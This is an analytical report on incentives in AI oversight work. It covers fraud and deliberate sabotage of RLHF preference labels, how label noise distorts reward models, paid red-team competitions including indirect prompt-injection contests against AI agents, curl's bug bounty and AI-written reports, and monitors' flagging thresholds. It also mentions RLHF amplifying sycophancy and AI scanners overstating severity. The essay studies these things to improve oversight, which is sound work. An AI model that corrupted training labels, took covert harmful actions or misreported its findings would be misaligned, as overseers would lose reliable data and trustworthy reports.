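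In account fraud, someone other than the person hired does the work, or one person runs several accounts. In Xu and Malkin's main survey on Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Xu and Malkin think this may indicate coordination, though unrelated people can also share a network provider. Good pay and careful work don't solve the problem of impostors, so the remedy is to check workers' identities, both at hiring and afterward. Identity checks matter most when the buyer is paying for expertise. If a stranger answers medical questions from a doctor's account, the developer will trust the answers too much.

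Sabotage is the least documented of the four, and the evidence here comes from one anonymous contractor. More time and clearer rules won't stop someone who wants the model to fail, although better treatment might stop some people from wanting that. In the CWA's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Most people with such worries presumably still do the work properly.

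One of the contractor's two methods is also easier to detect than the other. On 20 comparisons with known answers, someone who always picks the worse response would get all 20 wrong, which is easy to notice. Someone who picks at random would get about ten right and could pass for a tired or confused labeler. If nobody checks, though, always picking the worse response does more damage per label, because the errors are systematic rather than random. The contractor doubted that either method made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

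## How much harm do bad labels do to a trained model?

The contractor's doubt was reasonable, since one person's bad answers barely matter among hundreds of honest ones. But the harm grows with the share of labels that are wrong, and depends even more on whether the errors are biased in the same direction.

### Random errors

Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and call this share *p*. Now suppose that raters click the wrong button on a share *e* of items, whichever answer they prefer. A label for A can arise in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and clicks correctly, which has probability p(1 − e), or the rater prefers B and clicks on A by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)e. The sum is the preference that the developer observes:

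observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With *e* at 0.2, the 90% preference appears in the labels as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 74%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this formula for random flips. *ROPO* (2024) proves that a model trained directly on such labels in the usual way fits them best when it learns the observed preference rather than the true one.

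In a reward model, a 90% preference for A corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the two scores, and a 74% preference to a gap of about 1.05. The model still ranks A first, but by about half as much. With enough labels, random flips alone can't reverse a ranking as long as the flip rate *e* is below 50%.

A developer who knows *e* can recover the true preference by subtracting *e* from the observed one and dividing by 1 − 2*e*. At 20% errors, this means dividing by 0.6, which also makes any sampling error 1.67 times as large. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1.67², or about 2.8, times as many labels for the same precision. In general, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, which is about 6 times as many at 30% errors, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

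The rule is accurate for close pairs but underestimates the number of labels needed for clear ones. For the 90% preference, the developer would need 5.9 times as many labels, because the flips also more than double the variance of each label, from 0.9 × 0.1 to 0.74 × 0.26.

A rater who clicks at random is right half the time, so the error rate *e* is half the share of random clicks. If one of 300 equally productive raters clicks at random, the developer needs about 0.7% more labels to make up for it on close pairs. If that rater instead always picks the worse answer, the developer needs 1.3% more.

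### Errors that lean the same way

Now suppose 60% of careful raters prefer A, the shorter answer, and a fifth of all raters are in a hurry and always choose the longer one. A then gets 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of the labels and loses. If a fifth of the labels had instead been flipped at random, A would have won with 56%. With 100 of the biased labels, A would win by luck about a third of the time. With 10,000, it would almost never win, so buying more data would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

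Raters do seem to share tastes of this kind. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes research showing that raters tend to favor familiar text, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability, even when choosing between equally correct answers, and that the effect persists as preference data grows. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which replies that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

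Reinforcement learning can then strengthen the preference for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how this happens, but warns that the evidence in real models is mostly observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes.

It is less certain that time pressure causes this preference for long, familiar answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, but unhurried raters may like such answers too.

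### Adding noise on purpose

Researchers have measured the damage by deliberately corrupting labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a large reward model and treated its choices as correct. A smaller language model wrote pairs of answers, the reward model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers corrupted some of these picks before training the smaller model on them. They then counted how often the smaller model's new answers beat its answers from before this training.

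Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information. The steep fall fits the rule above, under which the number of labels needed also rises sharply beyond 40% noise.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for errors already present in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average score was higher for the answer that the human had rejected. The researchers then trained new models on separate parts of the data. Models trained on the fifth of pairs where the averaged scores most strongly favored the rejected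 answer did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next fifth learned almost nothing. Reversing the labels in the first group made those pairs useful for training. This suggests that many of the labels were wrong, although reward models can also share the same errors.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same dataset, swapped the labels on up to half of its 160,800 training pairs, and trained reward models of two sizes. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% wrong labels in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger. The flip-rate formula predicts that the gap will halve at 19% to 25% for preferences between 90% and nearly even, so the smaller model's result is below the predicted range and the larger model's is above it.

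Reward models are usually tested by how often they rank new pairs of answers as the human raters did. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on this test by only 0.9 points. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, and random swaps mostly narrow the gap between the scores. Wu also had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. A model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. But the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

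Wu's random label errors also produced a systematic error. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. When labels contain less information about quality, simple features such as length apparently affect the score more. Careless clicking could therefore bias a model toward long answers even if the clicks were random.

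The harm also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. But Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than errors spread evenly, probably because their labels on close pairs were at worst random, whereas Wu reversed every one. A careless rater who can't decide is more likely to guess than to pick the worse answer every time, so the result from Gao and colleagues is a better guide to carelessness. Wu's is closer to what happens when raters share a bias.

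*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports milder effects. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, a model trained on clean labels scored 0.843. Making a quarter of the labels random reduced this to 0.804, and making half of them random reduced it to 0.757. Only half of the randomized labels end up flipped, so the flip rates were 12.5% and 25%. Scores on safety questions fell least, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.

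### Honest disagreement

Pairs often have no correct label, though all these experiments assume that they do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, such as sloppiness or misread instructions, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or differences in taste. If half of the raters firmly prefer brief answers and half prefer detailed ones, the labels split 50–50, as they would if everyone had flipped a coin. Better instructions or more careful raters could fix random labels, but when raters firmly disagree, the developer has to decide whom the model should please.

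*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples by hand to find out why raters had disagreed. Common reasons were length, format and whether the model should have refused. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* reports that the study found disagreement on more than 30% of pairs in two preference datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. If the disagreement rate is close to 30%, errors that led raters to disagree affect fewer than 8% of pairs. That figure leaves out cases where everyone agreed on a wrong answer, but it is still far below the 39% of labels in HH-RLHF that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates to be noise. Although the datasets differ, an estimate that high probably counts some honest disagreement as error.

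Asking the same person the same question again is a more direct way to tell the two apart. People with a settled view will mostly repeat their answer, and people who click at random won't. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds on this by dividing the variation in labels into parts due to the item, the rater, the combination of the two, and the occasion. Carelessness is the likely cause if the same rater often answers the same item differently on different occasions, while a large part due to the combination of item and rater suggests that raters have different but stable tastes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass this check, because they will give the same answer both times.

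Researchers can also check whether disagreement is related to the raters' traits. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Random clicking wouldn't produce such patterns. But traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, so carelessness could still account for much of the rest.

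Asking raters to explain their choices is less useful than it sounds. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI answers and then wrote why they had preferred one. On 200 occasions, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed the switch 9% of the time. When they didn't notice, they wrote explanations as long as those for their real choices.

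### The 18.6% figure

In Ghafouri and colleagues' reanalysis of the PluriHarms ratings, removing the less consistent half of the 100 raters changed the majority harm label on 17 of 150 prompts, or 11%. They repeatedly drew five people at a time, from all the raters or from only one half, and recorded whether the majority rated each prompt above 50. They report that removing inconsistent raters changes 18.6% of labels, but this figure seems to include the 11 prompts whose label changed when they used only the inconsistent half. Adding those to the 17 gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

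Even 11% is probably too high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. They aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Careless raters will score as inconsistent, but so may careful raters who distinguish a question about preventing self-harm from a request for methods. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm as dangerous will look consistent, which could help explain why the consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive, but some of the raters they would remove may have read the prompts more carefully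 than those they would keep.

Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence from repeated questions. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When people rated two requests that meant the same thing, their ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, though this comes from only three pairs of requests. The researchers reject inattention as the main explanation because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but someone can pass such a check and still rate a greeting without thinking. They also leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

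### Can developers absorb the noise?

Large datasets, better training methods and AI raters can plausibly compensate for most label noise when the errors are random and occur at moderate rates. Models in these experiments learned something useful even when the labels were very poor.

More data helps less than the formula implies. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller, selected set and got no improvement in their reward model, whereas adding checked data kept improving it. Language models had labeled much of the unchecked data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human labeling noise. But if the errors had been purely random, 12 million more pairs should have helped.

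A second approach is to change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. But the developer has to estimate *e*, and the method assumes that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label. If raters favor length, the correction can increase the error. In the example above, A's true share was 60% and its observed share was 48%. The same correction with *e* at 0.2 gives 47%.

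Tests of such losses have had mixed results. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), they held up moderately well as the share of flipped labels rose, while ordinary training got worse quickly. The paper also proposes another loss that uses features such as length to learn which pairs are likely to have flipped labels. But on four existing datasets with no added noise, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) reports lower average scores for models trained with the loss from Chowdhury and colleagues than for models trained in the ordinary way. Removing suspect pairs raised the scores under both methods, so the corrected loss hadn't fully compensated for the noise.

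Yeh and Li mainly compared 13 ways of cleaning data. The best method had six reward models vote on each pair and dropped the pair if most of them disagreed with its label. This raised the trained model's average score on all four datasets, from 6.0 to 7.3 on HH-RLHF. But dropping a pair only when all six disagreed with its label roughly halved the score on a safety dataset. Removing pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels, partly because many pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, that no label could fix. Another reward model assigned these scores, so some of the gain may come from biases that reward models share. Yeh and Li had no ground truth, so they couldn't check how many of the removed labels were wrong.

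AI raters reduce some of the random error. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three AI models that read the same written rules were unanimous more often than three people in every category of harm tested. Pairs of AI raters still differed on 10% to 20% of safety labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). AI raters also have systematic preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges prefer longer answers and text they can easily predict, much as people do.

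Liu and colleagues compared AI and human raters as filters for new data. Filtering by AI alone improved their reward model by 0.1 points, and filtering by people improved it by 2.3. In a separate test, human raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. Those who also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants, and had to check facts and code, added 3.2. Raters paid per item would have good reason to skip those checks, because they take time.

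### What outsiders can't see

None of these experiments varied how raters were paid. They show how wrong labels affect a model, but not how many wrong labels a piece rate or a tight time limit produces.

Much of the evidence also comes from one 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF, and from reward models far smaller than the language models that developers now sell. Wu's larger model tolerated about twice as many errors as the smaller one, so today's models may tolerate even more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Developers also pay many of their raters more than crowd workers earn and have reviewers check the work, which should reduce random error but not bias from tastes that raters and reviewers share.

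Outsiders can't settle this with public data. The major public preference datasets contain either one person's label for each pair or a single merged label, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters in these datasets rarely see the same item twice. A developer can show its own raters repeat items at little cost. It could also check whether its fastest raters choose the longer answer more often than its slowest raters do when the shorter one is known to be better.

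## What happens when red-teamers are paid for successful or new attacks?

A developer can tolerate some bad preference labels because they are averaged with thousands of others. Red-team findings don't average out, since one serious fault matters however many harmless conversations come with it. The developer wants to know what faults a model has across everything people might use it for, how much harm each could do, and where capable people searched and found nothing.

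A bounty pays only for successes, and often only for the first of each kind, but a failed search can also be very useful to the developer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault in how it handles medical records, and a red team searches for it and finds nothing. If the team had an 80% chance of finding such a fault, the chance that the model has one drops to about 5%. If the team had only a 10% chance of finding it, the chance drops only to about 18%. The developer therefore needs to know how thorough the search was, but a bounty gives red-teamers no reason to record this.

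Bounties also influence which faults red-teamers look for. Suppose a day spent looking for minor faults has a 50% chance of earning $200, while a day spent looking for a catastrophic one has a 1% chance of earning $5,000. The search for minor faults earns an average of $100 a day, and the search for a catastrophic one earns $50. The developer would have to offer $10,000 for the catastrophic fault to make the averages equal, and red-teamers who rely on the money to pay rent would still choose the steadier income.

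Once an attack has worked, the easiest way to earn more is to change a few words or aim it at another task, so a program that pays for every success will receive many near-copies. If it pays only for new attacks, red-teamers will argue that their variant is new and rush to submit it first. If payment depends on severity, they have a reason to exaggerate it.

Red-teamers may also hold findings back. One who could get $500 for a fault today or $2,000 for it in next month's contest gains on average by waiting if the chance that someone else reports it first is below 75%. Withheld findings go unrecorded, so this problem is hard to measure, and there is better evidence on the other problems.

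### Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022

Anthropic's early red-teaming shows that some of these problems appear even without a bounty. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the company hired 324 crowd workers to make its models say harmful things, without tying their pay to whether an attack worked. Most came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

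In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 workers made 80% of the 38,961 attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Some workers used a fill-in-the-blank sentence to produce many attacks with little thought, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to Mechanical Turk's piece rate. The models they attacked are long out of date, but a worker paid per conversation would have the same reason to do this today.

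The researchers' main comparisons between models held up when they adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill, so the uneven effort did little harm to that use of the data. It's harder to be confident that the data covered the range of possible attacks. The models had learned some programming, but the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the dataset. Pay may not be the main reason for these gaps, because the researchers had deliberately kept the instructions open-ended and didn't mention code.

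The project also showed how hard it is to define a success. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same five-point scale that the attackers had used for their own work. Agreement among the four raters (the three reviewers and the attacker) was only 0.32, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. These attackers had no financial reason to overrate their work, but a bounty based on the ratings would have given them one, and many cases would have been open to dispute.

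### Competitions that pay for successes

Public attack competitions pay for results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long competition in spring 2025 that offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack, which is less than a team of salaried experts would cost.

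But the 62,000 successful attacks revealed fewer than 62,000 distinct faults. The successes average 64 for every pairing of a model with a scenario. When the organizers built a test set from the results, they kept at most five per pairing, or 4,700 in all. They also found clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One template, with only the harmful request swapped, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one of Google's models. That template probably matters more to a developer than dozens of narrow attacks. The developer needs to learn about it only once, but a leaderboard that counts successes rewards people for using it repeatedly.

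The judging may also have inflated the total. An AI system judged attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. They had a reason to appeal when the AI wrongly rejected an attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one. Kerr's insurance company had the same problem, since few patients complained about being paid too much. The organizers used a stricter AI judge when they chose attacks for the test set.

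*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a $40,000 prize pool. To succeed, an attack usually had to make an AI agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Only 8,648 submissions (13%) succeeded, even though participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

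These counts leave out exact duplicates, which the organizers removed by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts. Changing one comma produces a new fingerprint, so the number of meaningfully different attacks could be much lower. The number of successes also rose roughly in step with the number of attempts throughout the competition. If participants had been using up a small stock of faults, successes should have become rarer. Either the models had many more faults to find, or people kept reusing attacks that worked, and we can't tell which from the totals.

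The organizers reduced the neglect of some models by hiding the models' names and giving each participant a random default model. Most models ended up with 130 to 160 attackers. Effort was still uneven across scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results.

Anthropic has used a stricter rule to avoid paying for easy variants. In a test of a new safeguard that it reported in February 2025, it offered up to $15,000 for a single attack that would get a model to answer all ten of its forbidden questions. The 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. Knowing roughly how long they tried makes the result far more informative than an unclaimed prize alone, although the safeguard also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

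Organizers who host the attacks can also record the failures. In the contest behind *APort Vault* (2026), people tried to make a payment agent send money it wasn't allowed to send. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest of five levels, but the organizers kept the 853 attacks on it. We could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 280 attacks would succeed, but only if these attacks were independent and typical of future ones. They weren't independent, since many people tried repeatedly, and future attackers may be more skilled. Developers can still read the attempts to see what nobody tried.

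### What happened to curl's bounty

Software projects have used bounties for much longer. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in devices from phones to kitchen equipment.

In 2019, curl began paying through the platform HackerOne for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. By about the end of 2023, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had counted 415 reports. Of these, 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, and most of another 77 described ordinary bugs. By the time the bounty ended in January 2026, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

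The trouble came from reports that people had written with AI and barely checked. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI "slop" and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. A false report can take far longer to check than to write. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that assessing a report takes hours to several days and usually involves several members of a seven-person team. At four hours per report, the team would spend about 27 hours for each real vulnerability if 15% of reports were valid, and 80 hours if 5% were. The team's time would then probably cost more than the bounty.

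Stenberg tried other remedies first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, a form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours and none identified a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month to remove the incentive to submit badly researched ones.

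At first the flood subsided, but curl had also left HackerOne for another reporting system, so ending rewards may not have been the only reason. The project returned to HackerOne in March, without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). By April, reports were much better and were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, about the same as before the slop. About ten reports arrived each day during one bad stretch in October, according to Stenberg's update of October 24, 2026. Made-up reports had practically disappeared by then, and the team was struggling with the number of mostly accurate ones (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026).

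### How much of this was the money?

The quality of reports to curl improved after it ended the bounty, but AI models also became much better at finding flaws in the same months. Because curl changed its pay only once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Programs that kept paying for reports received many bad ones. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another large bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty program for open-source software. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. That same month, Stenberg described the unpaid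 reports to curl as typically accurate. This suggests that money attracts junk even when good AI tools are available. The comparison is loose, though, because Google may reject as invalid what curl would accept as a minor bug.

Other evidence suggests that bounties alone don't explain the rise in reports to curl. While curl was still paying, HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Curl also received more reports after it stopped paying. Money seems to have affected the share of bad reports more than the total number of reports.

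Researchers also exaggerate the severity of the bugs they report. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate a problem. Over the last few years, the curl team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high". People exaggerate even without a bounty, perhaps because finding a serious vulnerability in curl is good for their reputation.

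AI systems also overstate the severity of the bugs they report. In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. But Anthropic wasn't seeking a reward, so removing bounties won't necessarily make severity ratings accurate.

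Several programs have since changed what they offer. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions in March 2026. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. Google directed some researchers to a different program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. This could improve submissions, because someone who has to improve the code must understand the problem first. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work, but it may spread it among more people.

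### The case for keeping bounties

curl's bounty was worth the money for most of the time it ran. Stenberg told The Stack, a technology news site, that bounties had been good for open source. They reach people a project would never think to hire, and skilled outsiders don't share the staff's assumptions about what is safe.

It's less clear that outsiders need to be paid. In October 2026, the curl project fixed 22 vulnerabilities in one release, all after the bounty had ended. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), one was only the third high-severity vulnerability the project had announced since 2021. But curl is famous, so finding a flaw in it brings prestige, and AI has made the search easy. A developer that needs a chemist to spend two weeks testing an obscure model can't count on either advantage.

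A bounty that nobody wins costs little only if submissions are easy to check. In the APort Vault contest, software could check whether money had moved, and the organizers kept their $5,000. Checking was much harder for curl in 2025. Attacks on AI agents are often closer to the APort case. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used software to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, so tens of thousands of invalid submissions didn't need tens of thousands of human reviews. But software can't check whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their workers could judge this either. A bounty for such answers could give the few qualified experts more plausible reports than they can review.

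### Deposits, coverage and failed searches

One way to discourage bad reports is to charge a deposit and return it only if the report is valid. If the reward is *R*, the deposit is *D*, preparing the report costs *c*, and the reporter thinks it has a probability *q* of being valid, submitting it pays when

q > (D + c) / (R + D)

With curl's average reward of $1,150 and an AI-written report that costs $2, someone who pays no deposit can expect to profit from any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being valid. A $60 deposit raises that threshold to about 5%, and a $200 deposit raises it to 15%. Deposits would discourage fewer reports of serious faults if those faults earned larger rewards. With a $20,000 reward, a $200 deposit discourages only reports with less than a 1% chance of being valid.

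The formula uses the reporter's own estimate, so a deposit doesn't stop people who wrongly trust their AI. A deposit also keeps out honest people who can't spare the money. Stenberg rejected deposits for curl partly because they would exclude these people and partly because international payments and refunds would create more work, but he didn't rule out needing them later. A program that keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting reports, so a neutral party should hold the money.

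Deposits don't get failed searches recorded. Registered Reports, a publishing format in science, are a more promising model. A journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

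If both groups had tested equally promising ideas, and the whole gap came from unpublished negative results, about 54 of every 56 negative results would be missing from the ordinary papers. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, and some of the ordinary papers may have turned negative results into positive ones through flexible analysis. Scheel and colleagues call less selective reporting a plausible but unproven cause of the gap. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to believe that rewarding positive results is harmless.

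A developer could apply the same principle by agreeing on a search plan and a fixed fee with a red-teamer before the search starts. The plan would specify the area, the hours and the kinds of harm to look for, and the red-teamer would deliver a log even if they found nothing. Ganguli's workers already did part of this by writing a short description of their intended attack before each conversation.

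Paying red-teamers for each failed attempt would be a mistake. Anthropic's workers in 2022 earned the same whether or not an attack succeeded, and some responded by writing attacks from templates. Today an AI system could produce thousands of pointless failed attempts in an afternoon. The fee should instead cover an agreed area of search.

A fixed list of areas can include only the dangers the developer has already thought of. When Ganguli's reviewers sorted attacks into 20 categories, "Other" was a common choice. The researchers suggest combining assigned topics with open-ended searching, and pay could be divided the same way. With the $40,000 from the 2026 competition, an organizer could pay $500 for a documented search of each of the 41 scenarios and have almost half the money left for bounties. The organizer could also pay less for each further success in the same scenario, so that the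 tenth rewording of an attack earns almost nothing.

None of the competitions described here tried such a scheme, so the argument for it rests on theory and on the experience of scientific journals. The main danger is that red-teamers with a guaranteed fee will make little effort and report that they found no problems. Bounties on top of the fee would help. The developer could also have them test, without telling them, an older version of the model with a known serious fault. If a red-teamer misses that fault, their clean report on the new version is very weak evidence that it is safe.

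## What happens when human monitors are rewarded for alarms or for speed?

A red-teamer looks for faults, whereas a human monitor judges whatever an AI system does, and nearly all of it is harmless. Monitors can miss something harmful or raise a false alarm. Rewarding alarms usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and rewarding speed does the opposite.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

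Signal detection theory can describe how monitors decide which actions to flag. Suppose every action looks suspicious to the monitor to some degree. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but a routine command that deletes temporary files can look worse than one that quietly copies a customer list. The monitor flags any action whose suspiciousness passes a threshold. A harmful action counts as a hit if the monitor flags it and a miss otherwise.

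A monitor who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the monitor has to become better at telling the two groups apart. The theory measures this ability, called sensitivity, separately from the threshold. If H is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and F is the share of harmless ones, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

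where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 1% becomes −2.33. A monitor who catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 3.61.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, so 10,000 actions include ten harmful ones. The table compares this monitor with two others.

| | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
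| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward for flags or speed | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8% |
| Reward for flags | 9.5 | 999 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Reward for speed | 7 | 10 | 17 | 41% |

The monitor who earns a bonus for each flag catches 95% of harmful actions but also flags 10% of harmless ones. If the monitor could still tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before, they would catch 99% of harmful actions at the same false-alarm rate. The 95% figure assumes that someone who files a thousand reports instead of a hundred reads each action a little less carefully. Even at 99%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be for a harmful action.

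The extra flags may still be worthwhile if a miss is expensive enough. Suppose a specialist spends $10 worth of time on each false alarm, and each missed action does $10,000 of damage. The 899 extra false alarms then cost about $9,000 and prevent half a miss, which is worth $5,000. They would pay for themselves only if a miss cost more than about $18,000. A principal who looks at averages could easily overlook this loss, because all 1,009 flags together cost about $10,000 and prevent $95,000 of damage. The calculation also assumes that specialists stay alert when more than 99% of the flags they read are false alarms.

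A reward for speed instead discourages flagging. Approving an action takes one click, while flagging it means writing an explanation, so a monitor paid per reviewed action has a reason to flag only the most blatant cases. In the table, this monitor has the same sensitivity as the first but a higher threshold, which triples the share of harmful actions missed, from one in ten to three in ten. A manager who judges monitors by the share of their flags that are real would see a large improvement. If hurrying also reduced sensitivity to 2.5, the monitor would catch only 28% of harmful actions at the same false-alarm rate.

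### Do people respond to payoffs this way?

In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to detect a familiar object in a cluttered scene, varying how often it appeared and how much participants gained or lost by finding or missing it. Participants detected the object less often when it was rare, but a larger reward for finding it restored their performance. They quickly learned the most profitable strategy, and a model that assumed they were maximizing their reward predicted their behavior in every condition. A principal could therefore use pay to make monitors more alert to rare events, but a badly chosen reward would presumably change their behavior too.

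The scenes appeared for only a twentieth of a second, and the scheme mixed rewards with penalties. *Reward delays quitting in visual search* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave people up to three seconds and used only rewards. They had to say whether one of six bars was vertical. On half of the displays, a quick and correct "yes" or "no" earned about 1.5 US cents.

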